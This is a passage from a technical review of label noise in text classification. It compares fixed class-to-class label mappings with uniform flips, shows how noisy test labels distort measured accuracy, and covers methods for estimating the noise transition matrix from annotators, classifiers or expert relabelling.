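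The effect of unequal error rates can easily be mistaken for an effect of direction, as an earlier comparison shows. Jindal and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on TREC with uniform flips and with flips spread unevenly at random, where the most common wrong label gets on average about 46% of a class's errors. At a stated rate of 40%, accuracy was 69.1% under uniform flips and 64.1% under uneven ones. But with six classes, their formula for uniform flips makes only 33% of labels wrong at that setting, while the uneven flips make 40% wrong.

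Interpolating between the reported results to a true noise rate of 40% gives about 63% accuracy for uniform flips, which removes the gap. If the code followed the formula, the experiment gives no evidence that moderately uneven errors are worse than uniform ones.

### The effect of training for too long

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 108,000 AG-News articles with 40% of the labels wrong, using either uniform flips or their single-flip mapping to create the errors. They don't explain how they chose which class each class was flipped to. With clean labels, BERT reached 94.4% accuracy. Each figure below is the mean of five runs.

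| Training with 40% wrong labels | Uniform flips | Single-flip |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early, using noisy held-out labels | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| Continued until the training loss settled | 84.5% | 76.1% |
| Stopped early, with the true transition matrix built in | 92.3% | 93.1% |

With early stopping, accuracy did not differ measurably between fixed-mapping and random noise, even at a 40% noise rate. The four topics overlap little and the training set is large, so this is close to the case where neither kind of noise should, in theory, change many decisions. When training continued, BERT memorised wrong labels, and the two kinds of noise produced accuracies 8.4 points apart. This fits the neighbour vote, in which wrong labels win more often when they all belong to one class than when they are scattered across several.

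The early-stopping result has a limit. At 45% single-flip noise, accuracy fell to 88.9%, roughly where uniform flips left it at 60%.

Laya's result looks different from BERT's, and several things could explain it. Laya had about one fortieth of the data, and its partner labels were chosen because they were easy to confuse. Its accuracy on clean labels was only 86.9%, which leaves more room for overlap between options. Memorisation may also have contributed, but Khan and Misri used four passes through the data and didn't measure how well Laya fitted the wrong labels, so they can't tell whether it did.

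The usual ranking is reversed in the last row of the table, where Zhu and colleagues gave BERT the true transition matrix and it did better under single-flip noise than under uniform flips. At 45% single-flip noise, the matrix raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9%. It did not improve accuracy under uniform flips at 40%, because the order of the classes was already right and there was no shift to undo. A fixed mapping can therefore do less harm than random flips if it is known exactly, although it does more harm when it is unknown.

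### Wrong examples in a prompt

Some of the missing comparisons have been made for labelled texts used as examples in a model's request instead of as training data. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, used them this way with Jev, a commercial model that, like Laya, returns a probability for each option. For each new text, a program finds the 20 most similar texts in a labelled pool and adds up to three per label to the descriptions of the options.

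The wrong labels here don't change the model, and they affect only the texts whose requests include them. The model also doesn't average over thousands of examples. Its output resembles a vote among a few neighbours, combined with its own prediction from the text. The results therefore tell us more about the mechanism than about how much accuracy is lost when a classifier is trained on wrong labels.

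One test started with 1,057 texts for which the request contained exactly three correctly labelled examples. Bodner deleted or mislabelled one, two or all three of them. The wrong labels either each named a different rival class or all named the first of those rivals. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points.

| Examples changed | Deleted | Relabelled to different rivals | Relabelled to one rival |
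|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 47.0 | 67.2 |

The deletion column shows the effect of losing correct evidence. Relabelling the same examples also adds evidence for wrong classes, which lowers accuracy by another 27.6 points when all three examples change. Giving all three the same wrong label lowers it by a further 20.2 points. This additional drop from using a single wrong class averages 13.2 points across two and three changed examples, with a 90% interval from 11.7 to 14.7.

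This comparison nearly isolates the effect of concentrating wrong labels in one class, because both versions have the same number of wrong labels and the single rival class is also one of the three in the spread-out version. If that rival tended to be the most similar of the three to the true class, that similarity would account for part of the accuracy penalty.

The penalty was 22.4 points on commands to a voice assistant, 12.2 on requests that call for a particular software tool, and 4.9 on contract clauses. On new texts, Jev's average penalty was 13.8 points. Six other decision models also did worse with a single rival, by 2.8 to 10.1 points, as did a general chat model. On private datasets that no model could have seen in training, one of the six did better with a single rival.

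Adding up the evidence for each option explains only about half of the penalty. Bodner fitted a model that adds Jev's initial preference for each option to a similarity-weighted count of the examples with that option's label, and it predicted a penalty of 6.7 points. Jev therefore seems to respond more steeply than the model does as examples for one rival accumulate.

The penalty also depends on where the examples appear. Moving them from the option descriptions into a separate block of text cut Jev's penalty from 13.2 points to 6.8 but increased it for two of the other models. Because the penalty varies this much with the layout of a request, it can't be used to estimate a mapping's effect in training.

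### Similar classes without a single partner

Bodner also corrupted the pool itself, which is closer to ordinary label noise. A wrong label was either any other class or one of the three classes most similar to the true one. Similarity was measured by comparing the average position of each class's texts in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. This choice didn't depend on any classifier's mistakes, so the test avoids the problem with Laya's partner map.

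| Wrong labels in the pool | Loss with uniform flips | Loss with the three nearest classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 3.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 50% | 10.2 points | 19.3 points |

The 30% row averages three datasets and the other two rows average only two of them, so the differences between rows are approximate. At 30%, the difference of 3.1 points has a 90% interval from 2.3 to 3.9. The choice of similar classes therefore matters even when the errors don't all go to one of them. The errors in this comparison are still somewhat concentrated, since they are spread over three possible wrong labels, far fewer than the 19 to 149 possible under uniform flips.

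Accuracy fell most on texts where Jev was less confident. When its top probability without any examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, the 30% pool with similar classes lowered accuracy by 15.5 points and the 30% uniform pool lowered it by 7.9. When that probability was above 0.8, the losses were 5.3 and 2.9 points. The gap between the two pools was also larger in the lower-confidence group, at 7.6 points compared with 2.4, which is consistent with the overlap prediction.

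Rolnick and colleagues' result for handwritten digits pointed slightly the other way, but digit classes seldom overlap, so both results can be right. Together, the experiments make it likely that both concentration and confusability contributed to Laya's loss. The share of each remains unknown until someone trains the same model with an arbitrary fixed partner for each label.

### Several classes losing labels to one

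In all of these experiments, every class that receives examples from another class also loses some of its own, whereas "account" in the company's case keeps all of its own. Liu and colleagues used a strict one-to-one shift, and in Zhu and colleagues' single-flip noise every class loses the same share of its labels.

The label errors in Laya's training data partly followed a catch-all pattern, in which several options lose labels to the same one. On the urgency scale, a wrong label could only move to a neighbouring level, so the highest and lowest levels must both have lost labels to the middle one. But the middle level also lost a fifth of its own labels, on average, to one of the ends, which partly offset its gain and made the mapping milder than a pure catch-all. More generally, in any task with three options, if two are each other's partners, the third must share a partner with one of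 them.

The nearest natural case is a set of 2,045 Hausa news headlines that Zhu and colleagues used, with labels assigned by keyword rules. About half of the labels were wrong. The rules labeled headlines from several classes "world" and many political headlines "nigeria", and for the "nigeria" class wrong labels outnumbered correct ones. BERT reached 47.0% accuracy when trained on these labels and 83.6% when trained on human labels for the same headlines. On AG-News, BERT still reached 89.5% with 60% uniform flips.

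This contrast is hard to interpret because AG-News has over fifty times as many training texts and no run on the Hausa headlines used an equal number of uniform flips. It is therefore unclear how much of the 36.6-point loss came from the amount of noise and how much from its direction. Building the true transition matrix into training helped a lot with single-flip noise, but it left accuracy on the Hausa headlines at 46.6%. Keyword rules mislabel particular headlines, so the noise depends on the text, and the matrix gives only average error rates for each class.

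## Why ordinary test scores hide a fixed mapping, and how to detect one

A company usually tests a classifier by setting aside some labelled tickets before training and counting how often the classifier's answer matches the label. But the same annotators labelled those tickets under the same guideline, so the test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. Khan and Misri could see how much a fixed mapping lowered Laya's accuracy because they corrupted only the training labels. A company with a single set of labels can only measure accuracy against labels that contain the same kinds of error.

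Consider again the tickets that truly belong to billing half of the time, to technical 20% of the time and to account 30% of the time:

| Noise in training and test labels | Ideal classifier's choice | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips, 20% in each department | Billing | 45% | 50% |
| Billing and technical mapped to account, 30% in each | Account | 51% | 30% |

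A classifier that did not learn the mapping and kept predicting billing would have a true accuracy of 50% on these tickets but a measured accuracy of 35%. If the company chose between the classifiers by test score, it would therefore pick the less accurate one.

### A simulation with known correct labels

To compare measured and true accuracy, Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, generated artificial data for which they knew every correct label. Each of the 3,000 items had one feature with five possible values and one of five labels, whose frequencies ranged from 17% to 25%. They varied the strength of the link between feature and label across eight levels. They then simulated an annotator who made mistakes, either at random or by overusing the least frequent label, to produce 200 versions of the data with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained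 a small neural network on 2,000 items with the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

With random mistakes, true accuracy was higher than measured accuracy, because the network was often right where the test label was wrong. Overuse of one label reversed this once kappa was low enough:

| Link between feature and label | Kappa below which measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy |
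|---|---|
| Very strong | about 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong | within the range usually called tolerable, 0.67 to 0.8 |
| Weak | can be above 0.8 |

The weak case is the easiest to check by hand. If the feature carried no information about the label, the network's best guess would be the most common label. The overused label becomes the most common once annotators give it to about 7% of the items that belong to other labels. Two annotators who do this independently have a kappa of about 0.86, which most projects would accept.

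Many computational linguists treat a kappa of 0.8 as proof that data are good enough. Reidsma and Carletta trace the rule to advice about correlations between hand-coded variables, which applied only if the disagreement was random. Their own thresholds are probably somewhat low for real projects, because their simulated annotators made errors independently. Annotators who misread the same texts would have a higher kappa with the same number of wrong labels.

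The simulation is also very simple. Its network receives only five different inputs, so it can't memorise individual errors, and all of the inflation comes from the shift in the ideal decision.

### A network that has memorised its noise

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, cover the opposite case. They assume that a network with enough capacity reproduces the noise on new examples, so that it predicts class j for an example of true class i with probability T_ij. The test label is also j with probability T_ij. If the two errors are independent given the class, prediction and label match with probability

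Σⱼ T_ij²

For the two main kinds of noise this gives

uniform flips: (1 − ε)² + ε²/(K − 1)

fixed mapping: (1 − ε)² + ε²

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way. The second term is K − 1 times as large under a mapping as under random errors. The table compares such a network with one that has learned only the common pattern, for clear texts in ten classes with 40% wrong labels.

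| | True accuracy | Measured, uniform flips | Measured, fixed mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the common pattern | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Memorised the noise | 60% | 38% | 52% |

Memorisation lowers true accuracy by 40 points in both cases. The two networks still rank in the correct order on the noisy test, but their scores differ by only 22 points under uniform flips and 8 under the mapping.

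With the company's many-to-one mapping at 30%, a memorising network would have a measured accuracy of 72%, compared with 66% for uniform flips at the same overall rate. Its true accuracy would be 80% in both cases.

By these formulas, measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy only when ε is above 1/2 for a mapping or above (K − 1)/K for uniform flips, the same limits as for a majority vote. When classes don't overlap, a mapping with an error rate below 50% makes a damaged classifier look less damaged than random errors would, but not better than it is. The inflation in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation began at much lower error rates because the label was still quite uncertain given their feature.

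Chen and colleagues also use the uniform formula in reverse to estimate the noise rate from a measured accuracy, which requires knowing the kind of noise. With ten classes, a measured accuracy of 52% implies about 29% wrong labels if the errors are uniform. If they follow a fixed mapping, it could mean either 40% wrong labels and a true accuracy of 60%, or 60% wrong labels and a true accuracy of 40%.

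Their image networks came close to the predicted curves on CIFAR-10, but they chose a very large network to show the worst case. Text classifiers may memorise less. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on data with 40% single-flip noise until its loss settled, and its true accuracy was 76.1%, well above the 60% this model predicts.

### Larger models and wrong test labels

The errors in real test sets can favour some models over others. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, then checked some of the flagged examples by having five crowd workers judge each one. They estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong. In the three text datasets, the figure was between 1% and 4%.

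They then compared 34 image models on the ImageNet pictures for which the workers agreed on a different label. The large model NASNet ranked first on the original wrong labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, since a prediction that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one. But larger models also matched the wrong labels more often. They couldn't have done this on test pictures if the errors were random, so they must have learned a pattern in the errors.

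Correcting the labels left the ranking on the whole test set largely unchanged, because few pictures had been mislabeled. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabeled pictures rose from 2.9% to about 9%. Northcutt and colleagues don't establish the cause. The larger models may have fitted errors in their training labels, or their designers may have tuned them on validation labels with the same errors. They also didn't run the ranking comparison on text.

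### Comparing two annotators

The easiest evidence to collect comes from tickets that two people have labelled separately. The table shows the average results that two annotators with the same labelling habits would produce on the company's 3,000 tickets. In the first three columns, their errors are independent.

| | Uniform flips, 20% | One-to-one mapping, 20% | Many-to-one mapping, 30% in two classes | The same many-to-one mapping, errors on the same tickets |
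|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Account" labels from each annotator | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Tickets on which they disagree | 1,020 | 960 | 840 | 0 |
| Disagreements that involve "account" | 67% | 67% | 100% | none |

The first row compares label frequencies, which Reidsma and Carletta recommend as one way to find systematic bias. This works well if only one annotator overuses "account", since the difference between 1,600 labels and 1,000 is easy to notice. If both overuse it, their counts are similar and the comparison doesn't reveal the bias. The company then needs an outside figure, such as the share of resolved tickets that the account department handled. A one-to-one mapping leaves the frequencies unchanged when the classes are equally large.

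Reidsma and Carletta also propose looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and checking whether one annotator's label helps predict the other's. If the disagreements are random, it shouldn't. In their example, one annotator tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, while a colleague labels both types correctly. The pairing of "yes/no question" from the first annotator with "rhetorical question" from the second then appears among the disagreements more often than chance would explain.

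Removing the agreements creates an association by itself, because an annotator who chose "billing" can no longer be paired with a colleague who also chose "billing". As a result, an ordinary chi-squared test gives a value of 510 for the 1,020 random disagreements in the table, above the significance threshold of 9.5. The correct test treats matching pairs as impossible and checks whether the labels in the remaining pairs are independent, which statisticians call quasi-independence.

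Even the corrected test misses some patterns. If one annotator overuses "account" for every other class, the test attributes this to that annotator's label frequencies and finds no association. With only three classes, it also can't detect any habit that both annotators have to the same degree, because their disagreements are then symmetric on average and the test finds no association in any symmetric three-class table. The test is more useful with many classes, where a habitual confusion stands out as one unusually common pair. Reidsma and Carletta warn that a negative result doesn't rule out a pattern, for instance when too few items have two labels.

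The company can more simply count how many disagreements involve each department. If all 840 involve "account", something is wrong with that label, though the company can't tell from the count whether annotators put billing tickets in account or account tickets in billing. The last column has no disagreements, so none of these comparisons can detect anything there.

Krippendorff (2008), in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data*, proposes measuring the two kinds of disagreement separately and reporting both measures with an overall agreement coefficient. For complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta suggest repeating their simulation with the kind and amount of disagreement that the annotators seem to have.

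### Estimating the matrix from repeated labels

Repeated labels can also yield an estimate of T itself. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotators Disagree*, start from the table M, whose entry M_jk is the probability that one annotator chooses label j and another chooses k. If all annotators share the same T and err independently given the true class,

M = TᵀDT

where D contains the class shares. The company can count M, and if it knows D it can try to solve for T. To get a unique answer, Bucarelli and colleagues assume that T is symmetric and that every label is right more than half of the time. Symmetry means that annotators label billing tickets "account" exactly as often as they label account tickets "billing". This excludes one-way and many-to-one mappings from the start.

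They also give a shortcut for uniform flips and equally large classes, which needs only kappa:

ε = (1 − 1/K)(1 − √κ)

For the first three columns of the table, the shortcut gives 20%, 19% and 18%. The true overall rate is 20% in all three, so the estimate is fairly accurate even where its assumption is false. But it does not show direction, and in the last column it gives 0%.

Some assumption is necessary because two votes per ticket aren't enough to distinguish a one-to-one mapping from uniform flips. The mapping at 20% produces exactly the same table M as uniform flips at 18.6%, so collecting more tickets with two votes each wouldn't help.

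A third annotator makes it possible to tell a fixed mapping from uniform flips. Under the mapping, a ticket can receive only two different labels, so three annotators never give three different answers. Under uniform flips at 18.6%, they do so on about 127 of the 3,000 tickets. A theorem in *InstanT* (2023) generalizes this by showing that three "informative" labels for an example are necessary and sufficient to identify T. Labels are informative when T has full rank and so can be inverted. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) points out that this condition must hold for every annotator on every example, and reaches a less optimistic result without it.

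Three votes are still not enough to tell which class is which. A one-to-one mapping at 60% fits the votes exactly as well as a mapping at 40% in the opposite direction. The only way to choose between them is to assume that the most common label is correct, which would give the wrong answer here.

Like Dawid and Skene's model, these methods need annotators whose errors are independent given the true class. If all three annotators mislabel the same tickets, every estimate of T will show no annotator errors.

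### Estimating the matrix from a classifier's predictions

Most datasets keep only one label per text, so several explanations can fit the same labels. If 70% of the tickets with nearly the same wording are labelled "billing" and 30% "account", annotators may have mislabelled 30% of them, or 30% of the customers who write this may need the account department. More tickets would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, so nobody can identify T from single noisy labels without a further assumption.

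Zhang and colleagues assume that the data contain anchor points, though their method doesn't have to find them. It selects the solution whose predictions differ most from one text to another, since noise always makes classes look more alike. If the assumption is false, the estimate counts ambiguity as error. For example, if even the clearest billing tickets have a 10% chance of belonging to account, the method will estimate a 10% mapping from billing to account even if every label is correct.

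The usual anchor method estimates each row of T from a single text. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* uses a group of texts instead. It trains a selector for each class to accept at least a minimum share of the texts, choosing those where the label is as pure as possible, and then counts the given labels among the accepted texts.

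The method has an error bound for limited data, apparently the first for an estimator of T. One part of the bound grows as a label's probability in its own class gets closer to its highest probability in any other class. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the gap between these probabilities is 0.56 for uniform flips and 0.2 for a one-to-one mapping, so this part is nearly three times as large under the mapping. The other part covers sampling error. With three departments and 100 accepted tickets, this part is 0.29 at 95% confidence, larger than a 20% mapping. The actual error would usually be much smaller.

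A second way to estimate T is to pick a subset of examples that look correctly labelled, train a model on them and treat its predictions as the true labels, as in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026). If the subset contains many mapped errors, the model learns the mapping and the estimate of T shows fewer errors than there are.

If the finished classifier has memorised the wrong labels, as the image networks that Li and colleagues trained did, counting the training labels it disagrees with won't reveal those errors, so the count can't replace T. Counting disagreements on tickets left out of training avoids this problem. But a network that has memorised a mapping labels those tickets as a second annotator with the same habits would, so this check misses what a comparison of two annotators misses.

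Li and colleagues examine how each training example would change a trained network's weights. They flag an example if the pattern of changes fits another class better after they swap the label. On CIFAR-10, the number of errors this found was 54% to 96% of the true number, and on correctly labelled data it flagged at most 1% of examples. The errors it missed were mostly between confusable classes. On photographs of 1,000 classes, it caught 97% of the labels moved to a random species but only 49% of those moved to a related one. A low count therefore doesn't rule out a fixed mapping between similar classes, which is the kind annotators are most likely to produce.

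### How many expert labels are enough?

An expert can relabel a sample of tickets without seeing the existing labels, and the company can then estimate the entries of T directly by counting. Suppose that annotators label 20% of billing tickets "account" and make no other mistakes. The number of tickets the expert needs to relabel depends on what the company wants to know.

| What the sample should show | Billing tickets | Tickets drawn at random, if a third are billing |
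|---|---|---|
| At least one such error, with 95% probability | 14 | about 44 |
| A rate clearly above 5% | 27 | about 80 |
| Errors that go to "account" and not evenly to both other departments | 33 | about 100 |
| The rate to within 5 percentage points | 246 | about 740 |

The first row follows from the chance of finding no error among 14 billing tickets, which is 0.8¹⁴ = 0.044 if the real rate is 20%. However, a single error could be an ordinary slip. In the second row, the company concludes that there is a habit if at least four of 27 billing tickets are labeled "account". This would happen less than 5% of the time if the real rate were 5%, and 82% of the time if it were 20%.

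For the third row, five wrong labels would all be "account" only 3% of the time if errors went to both departments equally. A sample of 33 has an 82% chance of containing at least five errors. With more classes, fewer errors are enough to detect a fixed mapping. Among twelve topics, three wrong labels would all name the same topic by chance less than 1% of the time, and 21 tickets from the class usually contain three errors. But if the class makes up one twelfth of all tickets, getting those 21 takes a random sample of about 250.

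The company can save effort by sampling according to the existing labels, as long as it samples the label that contains the errors. A reviewer worried about billing who checked the tickets labelled "billing" would find all 800 of them correct. The 200 errors are among the 1,200 tickets labelled "account", where a sample of 17 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

If you check only suspicious tickets, on the other hand, you can badly underestimate the error rate. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a random sample of the ImageNet pictures that their algorithm had not flagged, and the experts judged 16% of those labels to be wrong. This raised the estimate for the whole set from about 6% to nearly 20%. Only about a fifth of these newly found errors had a single clearly better label. In most of the others, the picture showed both of the things the experts had to choose between.

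A second language model can help identify which messages experts should check first. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of the messages where Khan and Misri's independent labeller disagreed with the reference label, compared with 12.2% of the rest. The disagreements may come from wrong labels or just hard messages, and an expert could tell which.

The expert must not share the annotators' confusion. Someone who follows the faulty rule that any mention of an account belongs to "account" will confirm the wrong labels, no matter how many tickets they check. If the expert's labels are sound, they can also be used to test the classifier. If the classifier is right about 85% of the time, expert labels on 300 random tickets are enough to estimate its true accuracy to within about four percentage points.

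## Where a class-to-class mapping misdescribes annotator disagreement

A transition matrix gives every ticket in a class the same chance of being mislabeled. The chance probably varies, since some tickets are harder than others. Suppose annotators label 200 of the company's 1,000 billing tickets "account". Those 200 could be a random sample, or they could be exactly the tickets that mention the customer's account. The table covers the case where a careful reader could route all 1,000 correctly and the classifier has plenty of data.

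| | Random slips | Errors on tickets that mention an account |
|---|---|---|
| T(billing → account) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| True accuracy on billing tickets | 100% | 80% |
| Measured accuracy on billing tickets | 80% | 100% |

Both columns have the same matrix, but the errors affect the classifier differently. Random slips leave no pattern in the text for the classifier to learn. The systematic errors follow a rule that the classifier does learn, and the mistakes it then makes match the test labels and raise its score.

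### Errors borrowed from real annotators

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared artificial errors with errors that people had actually made. They used TweetNLP, a set of 1,827 tweets in which each of 26,435 words and symbols has a part-of-speech label such as "noun" or "verb". Experts supplied the labels that the study treats as correct. Crowd workers later labelled the same tweets, which produced a stock of real mistakes. Chong and colleagues put these mistakes back into the data in three ways:

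- **Dissenting label:** replace randomly chosen correct labels with a label that a worker gave instead.
- **Dissenting worker:** pick one worker at random, copy all of that worker's departures from the correct labels, and continue with other workers until the noise rate is high enough.
- **Crowd majority:** use the label that most workers chose wherever it differs from the experts' label.

For comparison, they also flipped labels uniformly and, separately, by class according to a confusion matrix. With each method they produced eight noise levels from 0 to 20%. They fine-tuned the language encoder DeBERTa on every version and tested it against both noisy and correct labels.

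True accuracy stayed high under uniform and class-dependent noise, even at the highest levels. Under the more realistic human errors, true accuracy fell steadily as the noise rate rose, while measured accuracy appeared to improve.

Chong and colleagues also trained models on data with 5% human errors, mostly from dissenting workers, and on data with all the crowd-majority errors, which made 20.5% of the labels wrong. Measured accuracy was 89.3% in both cases, but true accuracy was 92.8% with the 5% errors and 82.0% with the crowd-majority errors.

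The crowd's labels were 79.5% correct, so the model trained on them was hardly more accurate than they were. If the test portion had the same noise rate as the whole dataset, the two accuracies imply that the model repeated the crowd's mistake on between 48% and 68% of the wrongly labelled test words. It had not trained on those labels, so it must have learned when the crowd makes mistakes.

The losses support the same conclusion. Chong and colleagues measured the gap between the losses of wrong and correct labels using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one group's losses would have to shift to match the other's.

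| Wrong labels | TweetNLP | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-dependent flips | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | |
| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | |
| Naturally occurring errors | | 2.67 |

If correct labels have similar losses in each case, the model assigns a typical crowd-majority error about 27 times the probability it assigns a random error. A model flagged the natural errors in the film reviews, and crowd workers then confirmed them. Models flag labels with high losses, so the natural errors this one missed probably have losses even closer to those of correct labels.

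### News articles with human errors and matched simulations

Chong and colleagues don't say which confusion matrix they used for the class-dependent flips in the TweetNLP comparison, so the human errors could have done more harm simply because they followed a worse matrix. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *NoisyAG-News* by simulating errors with the annotators' own matrix.

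Sixty annotators, in three groups, labelled 50,000 AG-News articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, so that every article received three labels. Each group was right on 77% to 79% of the articles. From these labels, Huang and colleagues built three datasets:

- About 10% of labels are wrong if an article keeps its correct label whenever at least one annotator chose it.
- About 20% are wrong under a majority vote.
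- About 38% are wrong if an article gets a wrong label whenever at least one annotator chose one.

The researchers computed each dataset's transition matrix and then flipped correct labels at random according to it. They also tried uniform flips, flips to the next class in the list, and a standard form of artificial input-dependent noise, in which the text's features influence the wrong label. The table gives the average true accuracy of five pretrained language models, all trained with early stopping. The average was 93.7% with correct labels.

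| Source of the wrong labels | 10% | 20% | 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 93.0% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| Next class in the list | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Artificial input-dependent noise | 93.1% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| Random flips with the annotators' matrix | 93.1% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| The annotators themselves | 90.3% | 86.5% | 77.6% |

At 20%, the annotators' errors lowered performance by 7.2 points, while random flips with the same matrix lowered it by 1.1. The matrix therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the drop, and the rest comes from which articles the annotators mislabeled. At 38%, the matrix accounts for a little more than a quarter.

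This effect of location is much larger than the one Oyen and colleagues found on photographs. The artificial input-dependent noise in the table was also mild. The effect probably depends on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones among similar texts. Noise can depend on the text and still leave most labels correct in every group of similar texts.

Annotators often mislabel the same articles. In the dataset with 10% wrong labels, a label is wrong only where all three annotators were wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 1% of the articles. Even if all the errors had fallen evenly on two of the four classes and been independent within each class, the figure would have been less than 5%.

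Huang and colleagues also tested directly whether the errors depend on the text. They divided each class into clusters of similar articles and calculated how often the labels in each cluster changed to each of the other classes. They compared these rates with those from simulations that used the same class-to-class matrix. In the majority-vote dataset, the actual rates differed from the simulated rates about 11 times as much as two simulations differed from each other.

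The models fitted artificial noise late in training, as usual, but they fitted many of the human errors from the start, so early stopping can't remove those errors. On new articles that annotators had mislabelled, the models trained on human errors predicted the annotators' label more often than the correct one.

Even a correct matrix recovers only part of the accuracy lost to label noise. The best of six correction methods, which seems to use the true matrix, raised average accuracy from 86.5% to 87.4% at 20% noise and from 77.6% to 83.7% at 38% noise.

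The reference labels are also open to question. A story about a software company's profits could reasonably be Business or Sci/Tech, and the annotators may have drawn the line differently from the original dataset. The models predict the original labels with nearly 94% accuracy, so those labels follow a consistent convention, but some of the annotators' "errors" may follow another convention that is just as reasonable.

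### Why did a confusable mapping hurt Laya?

With Khan and Misri's mapping, Laya lost 7.4 points at 20% noise. This is hard to reconcile with two other studies, in which class-dependent flips did little harm to classification of tweets and lowered performance on news articles by about one point. The noise rate can't explain the difference, because all three studies tested rates up to 20%.

The number of classes doesn't explain it by itself either, since more classes help only if the errors spread over them.

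The class-dependent flips in the tweets may well have been far from a fixed class-to-class mapping. With ten classes, the earlier loss formula predicts a loss 2.2 lower for a mapped error than for a uniformly random one, and the gap grows with more classes. In the tweets, the distances for class-dependent and uniform flips differed by only 0.39. However, the formula fits these models badly. For the two-class film reviews at 5% noise, it predicts a distance of about 3, but the measured distances were near 5.

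Confusability alone doesn't make label errors harmful. The annotators' matrix for the news articles sends labels mainly to related topics, yet random flips that followed it did little harm at 20%. One reason may be that ambiguous texts, the ones a mapping affects, are rarer in the news articles, where a model trained on correct labels reaches 93.7%, than in data where it reaches 86.9%, as Laya did.

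Huang and colleagues also had far more data, training on about 11,000 articles per class, whereas Laya had an average of 78 rows per option. With so few similar texts, mapped errors can more easily decide the neighbour vote. Word tagging may tolerate random errors even better, because common words recur so often that the correct labels for "the" will outnumber the random errors. Human errors can remove this protection when they repeatedly fall on the same words.

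The most likely reading is that a class-to-class mapping does serious harm when texts are ambiguous or scarce, while human errors do harm even when texts are clear and plentiful. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. If the company's annotators err mainly on particular kinds of ticket, their errors may harm a classifier like Laya by more than the 7.4 points.

### Hard cases and the boundary

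Linguists suspected well before these experiments that annotators err mainly on hard cases. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) use a simple model of this in which items are either easy or hard. All annotators label an easy item correctly, and on a hard one each flips a coin, which may be biased towards the label that annotator prefers. They study how many easy items a classifier will get wrong because hard ones were in its training data.

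Suppose a training set has 10,000 items in two classes, and the labels of the 1,500 hard items are set by fair coin flips. In the worst arrangement, the hard items form a narrow band just to one side of the true boundary, with a few easy items between the band and the boundary. The coin flips would split the 1,500 labels about evenly, but an excess of 77 labels for one class is within the normal range of chance (two standard deviations, or 2√1,500). If this excess favours the class on the other side of the boundary, a linear classifier that minimises its training errors can reduce them by moving the boundary past the whole band, as long as fewer than 77 easy items lie between the old and new positions. It would then misclassify up to 0.9% of the easy items.

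This share shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of items N grows. With a million items and the same share of hard ones, it would be 0.09%.

This result assumes that annotators label hard items as if by flipping a fair coin. If they instead share a bias and label 60% of the hard items "account", the excess of "account" labels is 300 out of 1,500, and it grows in proportion to the dataset. Up to 3.5% of easy items could then be misclassified at any dataset size, so more data no longer gives the protection it would without the shared bias.

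The result also depends on the learning method. Choosing the linear classifier with the fewest errors weights all mistakes equally, but it takes too long on large datasets, so practical methods use other losses. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov analyse the voted perceptron, a linear method that adjusts its boundary after each mistake and combines the votes of all the successive versions. They place the hard items far from the boundary, deep inside one class. When the coin gives a hard item the other class's label, the method moves the boundary towards that item. In their simplified version, 15% hard items could lead to errors on almost 9% of the easy ones, even with fair coins and unlimited data.

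Oyen and colleagues likewise found that errors far from the true boundary did the most damage. Cross-entropy in a linear classifier also penalises distant mistakes more heavily, so such errors may shift its boundary too, though the 2009 proof doesn't cover this case. A flexible network could instead learn a separate region for the hard items without changing how it classifies the rest of the class.

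Annotators can agree on hard items by chance, so keeping only the items they agree on doesn't remove all the hard ones. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe a project in which two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and kappa is 0.8. If the 100 disagreements arose because each annotator labeled hard items by flipping a fair coin, about 100 of the agreed items are hard too. If five annotators all agreed on 660 of the 1,000 items, kappa would be only about 0.64, but just 3.5% of the agreed items would be hard. Annotators who share a bias would agree on more hard items than in this calculation.

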